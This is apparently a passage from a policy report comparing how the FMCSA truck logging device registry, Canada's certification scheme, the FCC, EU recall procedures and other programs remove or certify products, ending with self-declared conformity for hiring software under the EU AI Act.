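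After FMCSA removes a device, carriers keep paper or software logs for up to 60 days while they replace it. Overdrive's *FMCSA's ELD registry cleanup* (2026) reports that the agency encourages officers not to cite drivers for a missing logbook or an unregistered ELD during this period. For example, the agency removed devices made by Gorilla Fleet Safety on May 12, 2025, and enforcement against drivers began 60 days later, on July 11 (FMCSA, 2025).

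The timeline depends mostly on whether the provider responds. In the table, R is the number of days FMCSA takes to review the response, and the contesting provider uses all the time it has:

| Step | Provider does not respond | Provider contests and never corrects |
|---|---|---|
| FMCSA sends the notice | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Time to respond runs out | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| FMCSA makes its determination | Not needed | Day 30 + R |
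| FMCSA removes the device | Just after day 30 | Day 90 + R |
| Enforcement against drivers begins | About day 90 | About day 150 + R |

If the review takes 45 days, 195 days can pass between the first notice and enforcement against drivers. The device remains on the official list for the first 135 of those days.

Section 5.4 has no faster removal process for fraud. If FMCSA followed this section before the mass removal of November 12, 2026, it must have notified the providers by about October 13. Providers that the agency accused of erasing driving time would have stayed on the list for at least a month after that notice. FMCSA also doesn't have to mark a device as under notice, so a carrier could buy one in good faith on day 29 of the notice period and have to stop using it two days later.

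A carrier that used its device to hide driving time can also go on hiding it on paper for up to 60 days, because paper logs are easier to falsify than the records of an ELD that works properly. Ordering every affected truck off the road at once would prevent this, but it would also punish carriers that chose the device because it was on the government's list.

### How many devices FMCSA has removed

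FMCSA was already removing many devices before the recent campaign. Land Line's *Feds remove five ELDs from registered list* reports that 185 devices were on the revoked list and 917 on the registered list at the end of February 2024. FMCSA revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, so it revoked at most 21 in 2024. At least 164 of the 185 must therefore have left the registry before 2024, though providers may have withdrawn some of them.

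| Period | Devices removed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | At least 164 | Revoked list in February 2024, minus the most that 2024 could have added |
| 2024 | About 21 | Calculated from the 2025 figure and its growth |
| 2025 | 38 | FreightWaves |
| January 1 to May 20, 2026 | 41 | FMCSA's running total of 79 since January 2025, minus 38 |
| June to August 2026 | 16 | Press reports of separate removals |
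| November 12, 2026 | 133 | 121 revoked by FMCSA and 12 withdrawn by providers |

These figures add up to 190 removals in 2026 by November 12, five times as many as in 2025. Lockridge's November total includes the 12 withdrawals, but FleetOwner's does not.

The year's other removal counts have smaller discrepancies. FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026) counted 27 removals by March 4. Three more in early May and 12 on May 20 bring the total to at least 42, one more than FMCSA's running total implies, perhaps because the agency leaves out some devices it has reinstated. FMCSA's *Removed ELDs December 30 2025* (2025) lists five devices removed on that date, but CDLLife's *FMCSA knocks four ELDs off list of approved devices* lists four.

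The summer figure of 16 removals combines three reports. FleetOwner's *Carriers face enforcement risk after FMCSA revokes TruckStaff ELD* (2026) covers one in June, Guthrie's *FMCSA drops 10 ELDs from registered devices list* (2026) covers ten in July, and FleetOwner's *Five electronic logging devices removed from FMCSA registry over compliance issues* (2026) covers five in August. A week later, Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA* (2026) listed 15 revoked devices, which are probably July's ten and August's five rather than a new batch.

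A count of devices also overstates the number of companies involved. FMCSA counted the iPhone and Android versions of Safe ELD as two devices. Truckers News' *FMCSA continues purge, adds 14 more ELDs to its Revoked Devices list* (2026) attributed 11 of the 14 removals on March 4 to a single company. At most ten of the devices listed in CDLLife's *FMCSA knocks 14 ELDs off list off approved devices* (2026) could be from that company, but either way one company accounted for most of the removals.

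More enforcement is probably the main cause of the increase, because removals rose about ninefold between 2024 and 2026 while the registry grew only slightly. The timing also supports this explanation. About half of 2025's removals came in the last 11 weeks of the year, when FMCSA announced its stricter vetting of applications. Those removals include 14 revocations that Overdrive counted between mid-October and early December, and the ones on December 30.

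More fraud may still have contributed. As removals become more common, a dishonest provider has more reason to register several names in advance, which raises the count even if the number of dishonest companies stays the same. The dates when the removed devices were first registered would help separate the two causes. If most had been listed for years, FMCSA was catching up on old problems, but if most were recent, bad devices were still getting in.

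### Corrected devices, repeat removals and new names

When FMCSA announces a removal, it promises to relist the device and inform the industry if the provider corrects all the deficiencies. Section 5.4 has no rules for relisting. There is no waiting period, and a device that FMCSA has removed before faces no stricter test.

Some devices return quickly. FMCSA revoked eight within two weeks around New Year 2026 and had reinstated two of them by late January, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Are You Using One of These Revoked ELDs?* (2026). On November 19, a week after the mass removal, *FORZA ELD reinstated after FMCSA crackdown* (Guthrie, 2026) reported another return. A week may be enough to correct a manual or finish a software repair, but it is too short to learn whether a provider's support staff have stopped editing logs. FMCSA accused only some providers of such editing, and FORZA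 may not have been one of them.

Other devices came back and failed again. FMCSA removed CI ELD LOGS in late 2023 and then reinstated it, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Revokes 10 ELDs* (2023). On February 29, 2024, it revoked the device again, along with KSK ELD, which it had also removed and reinstated. This time, Land Line reported, the agency cited a specific requirement that an ELD without a printer must have a display an inspector can read without entering the truck. Anyone with the device could check this in minutes. Either FMCSA had not checked it before relisting the device, or the provider had changed the design since.

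A more recent device, DSGELOGS, went through the same cycle. FMCSA announced its removal on January 13 (FMCSA, 2026) and again on May 20 (FMCSA, 2026). The model number and identifier were the same both times, so the device must have returned to the list in between. Gorilla Fleet Safety also had devices removed in May 2025 and March 2026, but these may have been different products.

Land Line questioned how thoroughly FMCSA reviews such returns, since the agency can ask a provider for any information it needs. The magazine belongs to the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers and has long criticized self-certification, though the repeated revocations are on the public record. The agency may not be to blame for all of them. But Safe ELD's provider said it had already made the changes FMCSA requested, was "surprised by the removal" and did not know exactly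 what was still wrong. If so, FMCSA had explained the problem badly. The public announcement gave only the usual general reason, so outsiders can't check the provider's account.

A provider with another name on the list may not need to correct anything. Phoenix ELD's sister devices, Dragon and Action, stayed on the list for about seven months after FMCSA removed Phoenix. They may have registered before the removal, so this wasn't necessarily re-registration. But during those months, a Phoenix customer could have switched to either device and stayed with the same owners.

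The registry's details make related devices hard to trace. The ELD specification requires an identifier unique to each model and version, but two State ELOG models, both removed in January 2026, had the same one. One had the model number PT-30. Devices from two other companies, Club ELD and Dendra, had the model number PT30 and stayed on the list until March. All three companies were probably selling the same hardware. If the fault was in State ELOG's own app, FMCSA had no reason to remove the other companies' devices at the same time, but if it was in the shared hardware, those devices stayed on the list with the same fault for seven more weeks.

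### Who pays for a replacement

FMCSA told carriers in 2017 that they were responsible for periodically checking both the registered and revoked lists, and promised only to "make efforts" to notify affected users (answer reproduced in ELD Federal Requirements, *General FAQ’s*, 2017). After a removal, the carrier buys and installs new devices, trains its drivers and keeps paper logs in the meantime. The ELD rule doesn't require the provider to give refunds, so the carrier has to rely on its contract. J.B. Hunt and Werner had warned FMCSA about this risk before the 2010 rule.

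Suppose, for illustration, that a carrier has to replace the devices in 50 trucks. If each new device costs $150, and installation and training take three hours per truck at $30 an hour, the carrier pays $240 per truck, or $12,000 in all. It may also lose prepaid subscriptions. The total cost of the November removals could be small or very large, because FMCSA announced how many devices it had removed but not how many trucks used them.

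Carriers also have to guess whether their device will return. FMCSA strongly encourages them to replace it without waiting for the provider to fix it. Two of the eight devices removed around New Year were reinstated, so their customers would have bought unnecessary replacements by following that advice, while customers of the other six would have lost time by waiting. For the devices FMCSA revoked on November 12, the 60 days run out around January 11, 2027.

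When a logging device is removed from the registry, an honest carrier pays as much to replace it as a carrier that paid for edited logs and gained extra driving hours from them.

### The registry of driver-training providers

FMCSA keeps another registry, for companies that train new truck and bus drivers, which join by certifying their own compliance with the federal requirements. Since February 2022, most people seeking their first commercial license have had to train with a company on this registry.

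The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) reports far more removals from this registry, more than 6,800 in a year. In December 2025, FMCSA sent over 300 investigators to audit about 1,500 providers. Even if all of those providers failed, more than 5,000 removals must have had some other basis, perhaps missing paperwork or school closures. The total therefore doesn't show that investigators found 6,800 sham schools.

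Lockridge (2026) reported in *FMCSA Removes 110 Truck Driver Training Schools from Certified ELDT List* on September 1 that FMCSA was also targeting more than 160 other providers and starting a nationwide audit of the outside examiners who give driving tests for commercial licenses.

FMCSA first issued the removal rules for the training provider registry in December 2016, a year after the ELD rule. They also start by giving the provider written notice and 30 days to respond. But eCFR's *Removal from training provider registry* lets the agency remove a provider immediately for fraud, criminal behavior or willful disregard of the rules, or where public safety requires it. In other cases, FMCSA marks the provider on its website as facing removal, and the provider must warn its current and future students.

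A provider that promises to correct its faults has 60 days from the notice, so it gains no extra time while FMCSA reviews its answer. It can't avoid the process by withdrawing voluntarily after it receives the notice. After FMCSA removes a provider, the provider must wait at least 30 days before applying to return and must document its corrections. Section 5.4 of the ELD specification has none of these protections, although the same agency wrote both sets of rules.

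Students can still lose money. Training after the removal date is invalid, so someone halfway through a course may have to start again elsewhere. If students knowingly took part in fraud, FMCSA can also cancel training they completed before the removal.

### Revocation and expiry at the FCC

The FCC can revoke an equipment authorization if the applicant lied, if the product doesn't meet the technical rules or match the application, or if someone made unauthorized changes to it. In most cases it must follow the procedure for revoking a radio station's license. The FCC orders the holder to explain why it should keep the authorization, gives it at least 30 days, and offers a hearing in which the FCC must prove its case. This protection makes sense for a broadcaster that may have invested millions in its station, but the manufacturer of a cheap doorbell may have sold most of its units before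 the hearing is over.

In 2022 the FCC created a faster procedure for revoking authorizations when applicants falsely attest that their equipment is not on the Covered List. The holder has ten days to respond in writing, and FCC staff can then revoke the authorization without a hearing. The procedure would not cover a company that lied only about its US agent, as the FCC alleged Eken did.

Since October 2025, the FCC has also been able to block further imports and sales of previously authorized equipment that is now on the Covered List, while letting owners keep using it. This spares owners the replacement costs that truckers face, but leaves any security risk in the devices still in use.

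Devices that stay in use also need updates. The 2025 rules, which were meant to protect security, barred changes to covered equipment. The FCC began adding foreign-made drones and routers to the Covered List in December 2025. The ban would have stopped makers from sending security updates to products they had already sold, leaving millions of routers with known flaws. FCC staff waived the ban for such updates, and the waivers now last until 2029.

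In July 2026, the FCC proposed streamlining its revocation procedure and adding expiry dates to authorizations. An authorization now normally lasts until someone ends it, so the FCC has to find a bad product and build a case against it. With an expiry date, the maker would have to act to keep its authorization, and a shell company that had disappeared would lose it automatically. But honest makers would have extra paperwork for products with no known problem, and an expiry date several years away would do little about a gadget that sells for only one season.

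### Corrective action, recalls and alerts in the European Union

A product with the CE marking is usually not listed in a registry, so authorities act against the product itself. EU law distinguishes three remedies. Corrective action brings the product into compliance, for example by replacing a kettle's unsafe cord. Withdrawal stops the sale of kettles still in warehouses and shops, and a recall brings back those that customers already have. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not comply must take the appropriate step without waiting for an order. If the product is dangerous, it must also inform the authorities immediately.

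When an authority finds the problem first, it orders the company to act within a reasonable period. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the company normally gets at least ten working days to give its side before the order, but the authority can skip this step in an emergency. If the company does too little, the authority can ban the product or have it withdrawn or recalled.

Such a ban applies in only one country, but the CE marking lets the product move throughout the EU, so the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. For household electrical goods, they have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must also act against the product.

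An objection starts the EU safeguard procedure. The Commission consults the member states and the company, then decides whether the ban was justified. If so, all member states must take the product off their markets; otherwise, the country that imposed the ban must lift it. Sometimes the fault lies in a harmonised standard that the manufacturer followed correctly. The Commission can then start a procedure to restrict or remove the standard's presumption of conformity, which affects every product that relies on the standard.

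Authorities use Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products, to spread warnings sooner. An authority posts a product's description and photograph, the hazard, and the measures taken, so that other countries can look for the product. National authorities sent 4,137 alerts in 2024, the most since the system began in 2003. The public can also search the alerts, but an unlisted product isn't necessarily safe, since perhaps nobody has tested it.

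The kettle's maker needs no permission to return to the market with a corrected design and a valid declaration. A dishonest seller can offer the old kettle online under a new brand. Since December 2024, online marketplaces have had two working days to take down a dangerous product after an authority orders them to, but officials or the marketplace must still recognize the kettle when it reappears.

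Consumers are better protected than truckers against the cost of a product's removal. In a safety recall, the responsible company must normally let them choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, at no charge. This helps only if the company still exists and someone can reach it, which is often not true of unknown brands sold on online marketplaces.

The main procedures compare as follows:

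| Scheme | Normal time before removal | Faster route | Effect on users | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELD registry | 30 days if the provider is silent; up to 90 days plus review time if it contests | None in section 5.4 | Must stop using the device and replace it within 60 days | Correct the deficiencies; no waiting period |
| Training-provider registry | 30 days if the provider is silent; 60 days if it promises corrections but fails to make them; longer if it contests | Immediate removal for fraud or danger | Training after removal is invalid | Apply after at least 30 days, with proof of corrections |
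| FCC certification | At least 30 days, plus any hearing | Ten days to respond in cases of false Covered List statements; wider changes proposed in 2026 | Can continue using the product if the FCC only blocks imports and sales | Apply for a new certification, unless the equipment is on the Covered List |
| CE marking | At least ten working days to be heard, then a reasonable period to act | Immediate measures in an emergency | Return the product in a recall, normally for a free remedy | Correct the product and make a valid declaration |

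## Whether independent certification works better

FMCSA removes bad logging devices after carriers have bought them, whereas Canada requires an independent test before a device goes on sale. Canada's technical standard closely follows the American one, and many trucks cross the border, so the Canadian scheme is the nearest thing to a trial of what the United States would gain by giving up self-certification.

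### Canada's certified logging devices

A company that wants to sell an ELD in Canada picks a certification body, signs an agreement with it and pays for the testing, according to Transport Canada, the federal transport department. *Questions and Answers on Electronic Logging Devices (ELDs)*, from the same department, lists two accredited bodies, FPInnovations and COMDriver Technologies. If the device passes, the certifier issues a number that the maker must embed in its software, and the device goes on a public list. The maker must also report any later update to the certifier, which decides what happens next. In the United States, the maker alone judges what counts as a new version. Canada's rule is better, but it still depends on the maker reporting the update.

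Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification* put Canada's list at 113 devices in late 2025, when FMCSA's registry had more than 1,000. By June 2026, Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices* had 117 entries. Canada has only about an eighth of the US population, so the lists are roughly in proportion to the two countries, which weakens the comparison that supporters of certification like to make. But the number of suppliers doesn't have to grow with the market. Most companies that sell an ELD in the United States could offer nearly the same product in Canada, and the great majority haven't.

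Cost is a likely reason. If certification cost, say, $50,000, a supplier with 20,000 devices in use would pay $2.50 per device, while a reseller with 100 customers would pay $500 per customer. That could keep out a small reseller even if its device would pass the test. Registering five names in advance would also be expensive for a dishonest provider. In Overdrive's *'White label' ELD cheater network uncovered in NMFTA research*, Ohr, of the freight association NMFTA, says Canada doesn't have the American problem of "chameleon" ELDs, which come back under new names. Ohr is campaigning for compulsory testing, but the cost of certifying each new name makes the claim plausible.

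Certification also takes time. The supplier Isaac got its certificate after "many months of evaluation and testing", Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Canada required ELDs from June 2021 but did not fully enforce the rule until January 2023, partly because few certified devices were available at the start.

There is little evidence on fraud in Canada. Transport Canada concedes that no system is immune to misuse and gives the example of a driver who borrows someone else's login. A certified device will accept the borrowed login, just as the ELD in the Virginia bus crash accepted an invented driver. The fine for tampering is C$1,000 for a driver and C$2,000 for a carrier. When asked whether ELDs reduce fatigue, the department said it had no Canadian data and quoted American figures, including an 11.7% lower crash rate among carriers that use the devices. Makers certify their own ELDs in the United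 States, so those figures can't show that independent certification makes roads safer.

Canada's third-party certification scheme has also caused confusion over delisting. Mike Millian, president of the Private Motor Truck Council of Canada, found a new page of "No Longer Certified" devices while checking the official list. He had heard nothing about it beforehand, according to trucknews.com's *When is a decertified ELD not a decertified ELD?* At least some of the entries were harmless. Heavy Duty Trucking found that one of them, Big Road ELD, was also on the certified list under a number from a different certification body, with only that number and the software version changed. The page is therefore little evidence of fraud, but it shows that carriers in a third-party scheme can also be the last to learn that their device's status has changed.

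Judging by Canada's experience, testing before sale probably keeps out devices that lack required functions and many of the resellers that clutter the American registry. But nobody has shown that it stops a provider's staff from editing logs later. A certifier can confirm that a device keeps the original record after an edit, but it can't predict who will have access to the provider's database a year later.

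### The American Trucking Associations' plan

The American Trucking Associations (ATA) adopted a policy supporting third-party certification in October 2025. Kevin Grove, ATA's director of safety and technology policy, told Transport Topics that more scrutiny at the start would make it harder for bad actors to enter the market. The inspectors' organization, CVSA, wants Congress to require FMCSA to set up a certification process.

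On November 16, 2026, days after FMCSA's largest removal of devices, ATA published *The Road to ELD Certification*. It makes six recommendations, three of which ATA believes FMCSA could carry out fairly quickly without new regulations, as Lockridge reported. AiSeek's *ATA proposes six steps after FMCSA revokes authorization for 133 ELDs* (2026), a digest of trade press reports, gives more detail. FMCSA would pay for a system to accredit outside certifiers but would keep control of technical matters and enforcement. Companies that register ELDs would have to prove they have a U.S. presence. Software would search logs for file numbers out of sequence, impossible distances and altered driver details, and a person would review whatever it flagged. ATA also wants reviews to continue after approval so that devices stay compliant as technology changes, according to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap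 to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026).

The log screening may do more good than the certificate, at least at first, because software can spot impossible speeds across thousands of trucks. A careful provider could still evade the screening. Jeremy Disbrow of CVSA says tampered logs usually look perfect, and that some providers also alter the shipping papers to match.

The plan may be sound, but ATA's members have a commercial interest in it because they compete with carriers that cheat. Zach Meiborg, who runs a midsized carrier in Illinois, estimated that breaking the limits on hours can make a carrier up to 50 cents per mile cheaper.

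The main objections to outside certification are expense and delay, which FMCSA cited when it rejected the idea in 2007 and 2010. Capacity is a real problem. Canada had 117 certified devices five years after its mandate began, about 23 a year. At that pace, the United States would need more than 40 years to review 1,000 devices. The actual wait would be far shorter, because an American program would presumably have more certifiers and most of those devices are copies of a much smaller number of products. But FMCSA would still have to decide what carriers may use in the meantime.

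A more fundamental objection is that certification checks a device before approval, but cheating can happen afterward. In the worst cases FMCSA described in November, carriers called a support line and had their driving time erased. A device could pass every laboratory test and still come with such a support line. ATA proposes to keep checking providers after approval, but that requires investigators as well as laboratories.

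FMCSA had scheduled a proposed rule on ELDs for November 2026 but had apparently not published it by early December. *FMCSA's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (Wiseman, 2026) described the rule's possible aims as clearer wording, revised technical specifications, simpler requirements and devices that are easier to use. Independent certification was not among them, although the agency's head, Derek Barrs, has vowed to end self-certification. The project began with a request for comments in 2022, and ATA suggested building on it to find out whether any organizations were willing to accredit certifiers. Once FMCSA publishes the proposal, it must still collect comments and write a final rule, so manufacturers will keep certifying their own ELDs for some time.

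### Comparisons of toys and appliances

Toys allow a broader comparison because the United States and the EU regulate them differently. In the EU, a toy maker that follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant hazards can assess its own product. In the United States, a 2008 law requires makers and importers to have children's toys tested by an independent laboratory. The maker or importer still signs the certificate, so this is self-certification by NIST's definition, even though the outside test is compulsory.

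Derek Larson and Sara Jordan compared the two systems in *Playing it safe* (2019), using official records of unsafe toys, and concluded that the American approach worked better. US toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 31 in 2013, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

It is hard to say how much of this drop came from the outside tests. The same law set strict limits on lead, made the voluntary toy standard compulsory and raised the maximum fine for a series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million. Recalls had also already fallen to 50 in the 2009 fiscal year, before the commission began enforcing outside testing against the full toy standard at the end of 2011. Tests for lead paint and small parts had started earlier and may explain some of the early drop. The 2008 count was also unusually high because it followed a scandal over lead paint on Chinese-made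 toys, when people were looking harder for dangerous toys.

Recalls also depend on how many toys officials inspect, and the EU's alert system collects reports from more than two dozen national authorities with different budgets and priorities. Larson and Jordan's result is evidence for outside testing, but it can't separate the effect of testing from the effects of other differences between the two markets.

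In the mid-2010s, the testing industry's international federation, IFIA, bought small electrical appliances in shops and had them tested. About 17% of the products that relied on the maker's own declaration had dangerous faults, compared with under 1% of those with an independent certificate.

IFIA's members sell certification, so they gain if governments believe these numbers. One strength of the survey is that it tested the products themselves instead of counting recalls. Its main weakness is that makers chose which group to be in. Those that pay for an extra safety mark are often established brands that would have made a safe product anyway. Suppose that careful makers have a failure rate of 1% and careless ones 20%, and that only careful makers buy certificates. Certified products would then fail one-twentieth as often as the careless makers' products, even if the certifier did nothing.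 A fair test would assign products to the two routes at random, which no government is likely to do with electrical safety.

### Energy Star after 2011

Energy Star switched from self-certification to independent certification in 2011, so we can compare the same program under both. Its certifiers must now retest at least a tenth of the models each year. A manufacturer's own laboratory can still run the original tests if a certifier supervises it, which keeps costs down for large companies.

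EPA's summaries of the retests show that well over 90% of models usually pass, but products may have done just as well before the reform. In 2009, EPA's inspector general had 60 labeled products tested, and 59 met the standard. The sample was so small that the true failure rate could have been as high as about 9%. The later retests also include models that someone already suspected, which raises the measured failure rate.

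The reform clearly made it harder to list invented products like GAO's. There is much less evidence that it made real refrigerators more efficient, because most of their makers seem to have been honest already. Before an agency pays for certification, it therefore needs to know whether its problem is invented products or dishonest claims about real ones. The ELD registry has both companies that appear to be fake and real devices from dishonest providers, and an entry check helps mainly with the fake companies.

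### Test laboratories the FCC no longer accepts

Certification of phones and Wi-Fi equipment depends on laboratories, and the FCC has lost confidence in some of them. The FCC (2026) said in April that it had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 "Bad Labs" since adopting new rules the year before. By July, its count of entities removed from the authorization system had risen to 28.

These numbers don't show how many laboratories faked or botched a test. In April the FCC called all 23 threats to national security, and in July it cited improper conduct or unacceptable security risks for the 28. Under the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025), a laboratory loses recognition if a "prohibited entity", such as a company on the Covered List or certain lists of Chinese military companies, owns at least 10% of it, even if the laboratory's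 tests are accurate. A laboratory can also lose recognition for giving false information about its owners, which is misconduct but doesn't show that its measurements were wrong.

Conversely, a laboratory with acceptable owners may be careless or too eager to please its clients. Accreditation bodies are responsible for detecting such problems, and must reassess each laboratory at least every two years. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), these bodies do not consider national security. The ownership and accreditation checks therefore barely overlap, and passing one is little evidence that a laboratory would pass the other.

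About 75% of the devices the FCC certifies are tested in laboratories in China. The FCC has proposed to stop recognizing laboratories in countries that have no reciprocal agreement with the United States, phasing them out over two years. It had a similar restriction until 2015. If the proposal takes effect, makers will have to find other laboratories for a large share of their products, and the remaining laboratories could charge more or develop backlogs. The FCC has also created a faster review for some devices tested in the United States or in countries with such agreements.

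### A notified body and a trust seal

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing organization. PIP's paperwork described medical-grade silicone, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial kind. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

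TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so employees had time to hide the industrial silicone. The French regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, and PIP's founder later went to prison. US officials had found serious manufacturing problems at PIP in a single inspection in 2000, although they were looking at its saline implants.

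In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a maker's business records. They had to act only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Yet PIP's purchase records could have revealed the fraud, because the company was buying far too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it sold. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires at least one surprise audit every five years for devices of this kind, which is an improvement, but a dishonest maker could still go years without one.

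PIP deceived its certifier, but a certifier can also do harm by being too easy to satisfy, as Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006). Edelman checked websites that paid for a privacy seal from TRUSTe against ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for spam, unwanted software and similar problems. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all sites tested.

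Edelman argues that a site with a bad reputation gains more from a seal than a site people already trust, so a seal that is easy to get attracts the less trusted sites. The appliance survey had the opposite selection problem, since careful makers probably bought the certificates. Sites with a seal from the stricter BBBOnline program did slightly better than average, which suggests that a certifier's standards determine what kind of customer it attracts.

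One weakness of this comparison is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor measured a wider range of bad behavior, so a site could follow its privacy policy and still annoy its visitors. But the Federal Trade Commission also alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

### The Gujarat experiment

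TRUSTe and TÜV Rheinland were both paid by the companies they were supposed to check. A field experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, tested what happens when auditors are no longer paid by the companies they audit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client, and factories had no reason to pay for careful work. The regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports, but it seldom had independent measurements to compare with theirs.

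The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the factories under a new system for two years, while the rest continued as before. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting the factory choose. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated the readings at about a fifth of the sites, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

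Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it didn't.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported honestly on the factories the researchers had assigned to them but kept reporting too favorably on the ones that had hired them. Since the same people could measure accurately when they had an incentive to, poor training or bad equipment didn't cause the false reports.

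The factories also cut their average emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' readings were spread). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator tended to punish extreme violations severely and overlook small ones.

Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Back-checks alone could have had a large effect. If an auditor falsifies the readings at ten factories and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that none is back-checked is about 11% (0.8^10). But a back-check does little if nothing happens to an auditor who fails it, and a factory that could still choose its auditor would look for one willing to take the risk.

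An air pollution audit in India is also quite different from a test of a truck logging device. Emissions change from day to day, while a device's functions stay the same until someone updates the software, so a false test report on a device should be easier to expose. But assessors have the same incentive to report favorable results whenever makers can choose them and take their business elsewhere. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

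### When outside certification helps

In most certification schemes, the maker still chooses and pays the assessor:

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who repeats the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian ELDs | The maker | The maker | The certifier may, after an update |
| FCC certification | The maker | The maker | The certifier, on a sample of products |
| Energy Star since 2011 | The maker | The maker | The certifier, on at least a tenth of models a year |
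| PIP implants | The maker | The maker | Nobody routinely tested finished implants |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent engineers, at about a fifth of sites |

Energy Star suggests that certification can work reasonably well even if the maker pays, as long as someone retests products later. It helps if the retester is independent of the original certifier, who would have to admit a mistake if the product failed. When a false certificate could kill people, or when nobody can easily repeat the test, it is safer if makers don't pay their certifiers directly. An agency could collect the same fee from every maker and assign the certifier itself. For ELDs this would cost little more than Canada's scheme, but it would stop makers from shopping around. If makers still choose, a certifier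 should at least be able to see whether another one has already rejected the device. The question of who picks the certifier also applies to outside assessors of AI developers.

The certifier also has to examine the product that customers get. TÜV Rheinland inspected a factory that was expecting visitors, and Volkswagen's cars detected the official test. A certifier can avoid some of this by buying products in shops and inspecting factories unannounced. With ELDs, it could open an account as an ordinary carrier, call the support line and ask someone to erase two hours of driving. That would test for the fraud FMCSA described much more directly than more laboratory testing would.

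An honest report changes behavior only if the regulator acts on it. The Gujarat factories that cut their pollution most were the ones the regulator was likely to punish. An independent certifier might catch more dishonest ELD providers, but under the current rules most of those caught would lose only their listing.

Finally, the harm has to be large enough to justify testing every product. Suppose a test costs $5,000 and there are 1,000 models of power supply. Testing them all before sale would cost $5 million, while testing a random tenth after sale would cost $500,000. If 100 models are bad, the random tests would find about ten. That may be enough for a product that only causes static on a neighbor's radio, especially if the fines are high and regulators can make the seller pay them. It isn't enough for breast implants, because patients would already have the other 90 bad models in their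 bodies.

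## Self-declared conformity under AI law

Under the EU AI Act, the makers of most high-risk AI systems, including software that helps decide who gets a job, will declare their own products compliant. This duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), postponed it to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools. No maker has had to declare compliance yet, so there are no figures on false declarations. The nearest evidence comes from New York City, which has regulated hiring software since 2023, and from checks on what AI developers have promised or claimed about their own models.

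### From classification to the CE mark

Under the AI Act, a company that sells software which reads job applications and scores each candidate from 0 to 100 is a "provider". So is a company that has an AI system developed and sells it under its own name, according to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. A firm that sells someone else's scoring software under its own brand would therefore have to make its own declaration, as resellers of truck logging devices do.

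The provider starts by classifying its own product. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6 exempts systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting applications by language, but never systems that profile people. Software that scores candidates almost certainly profiles them, so this provider couldn't honestly use the exemption. A provider that does use it must document its assessment and register the system in the EU database. Since the 2026 amendments, the database entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons.

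For a high-risk hiring tool, Article 43 requires internal control, which Annex VI describes in three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for areas such as design, testing and data handling) meets the Act. It then compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems. Finally, it confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. Nobody outside the company takes part, and Annex VI names no test that the tool must pass.

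Under Article 47, the provider then signs the declaration of conformity, as a kettle maker would. Because the software handles personal data, the declaration must also state that the software complies with EU data protection law, so one signature covers both that law and the AI Act. Finally, Article 48 requires the CE mark. Since software has no casing, the provider can display the mark on the screen where customers use the tool.

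Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many makers of hiring software are probably small enough to use the simplified form, which saves them money but gives inspectors less to check.

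### Which AI systems need a notified body

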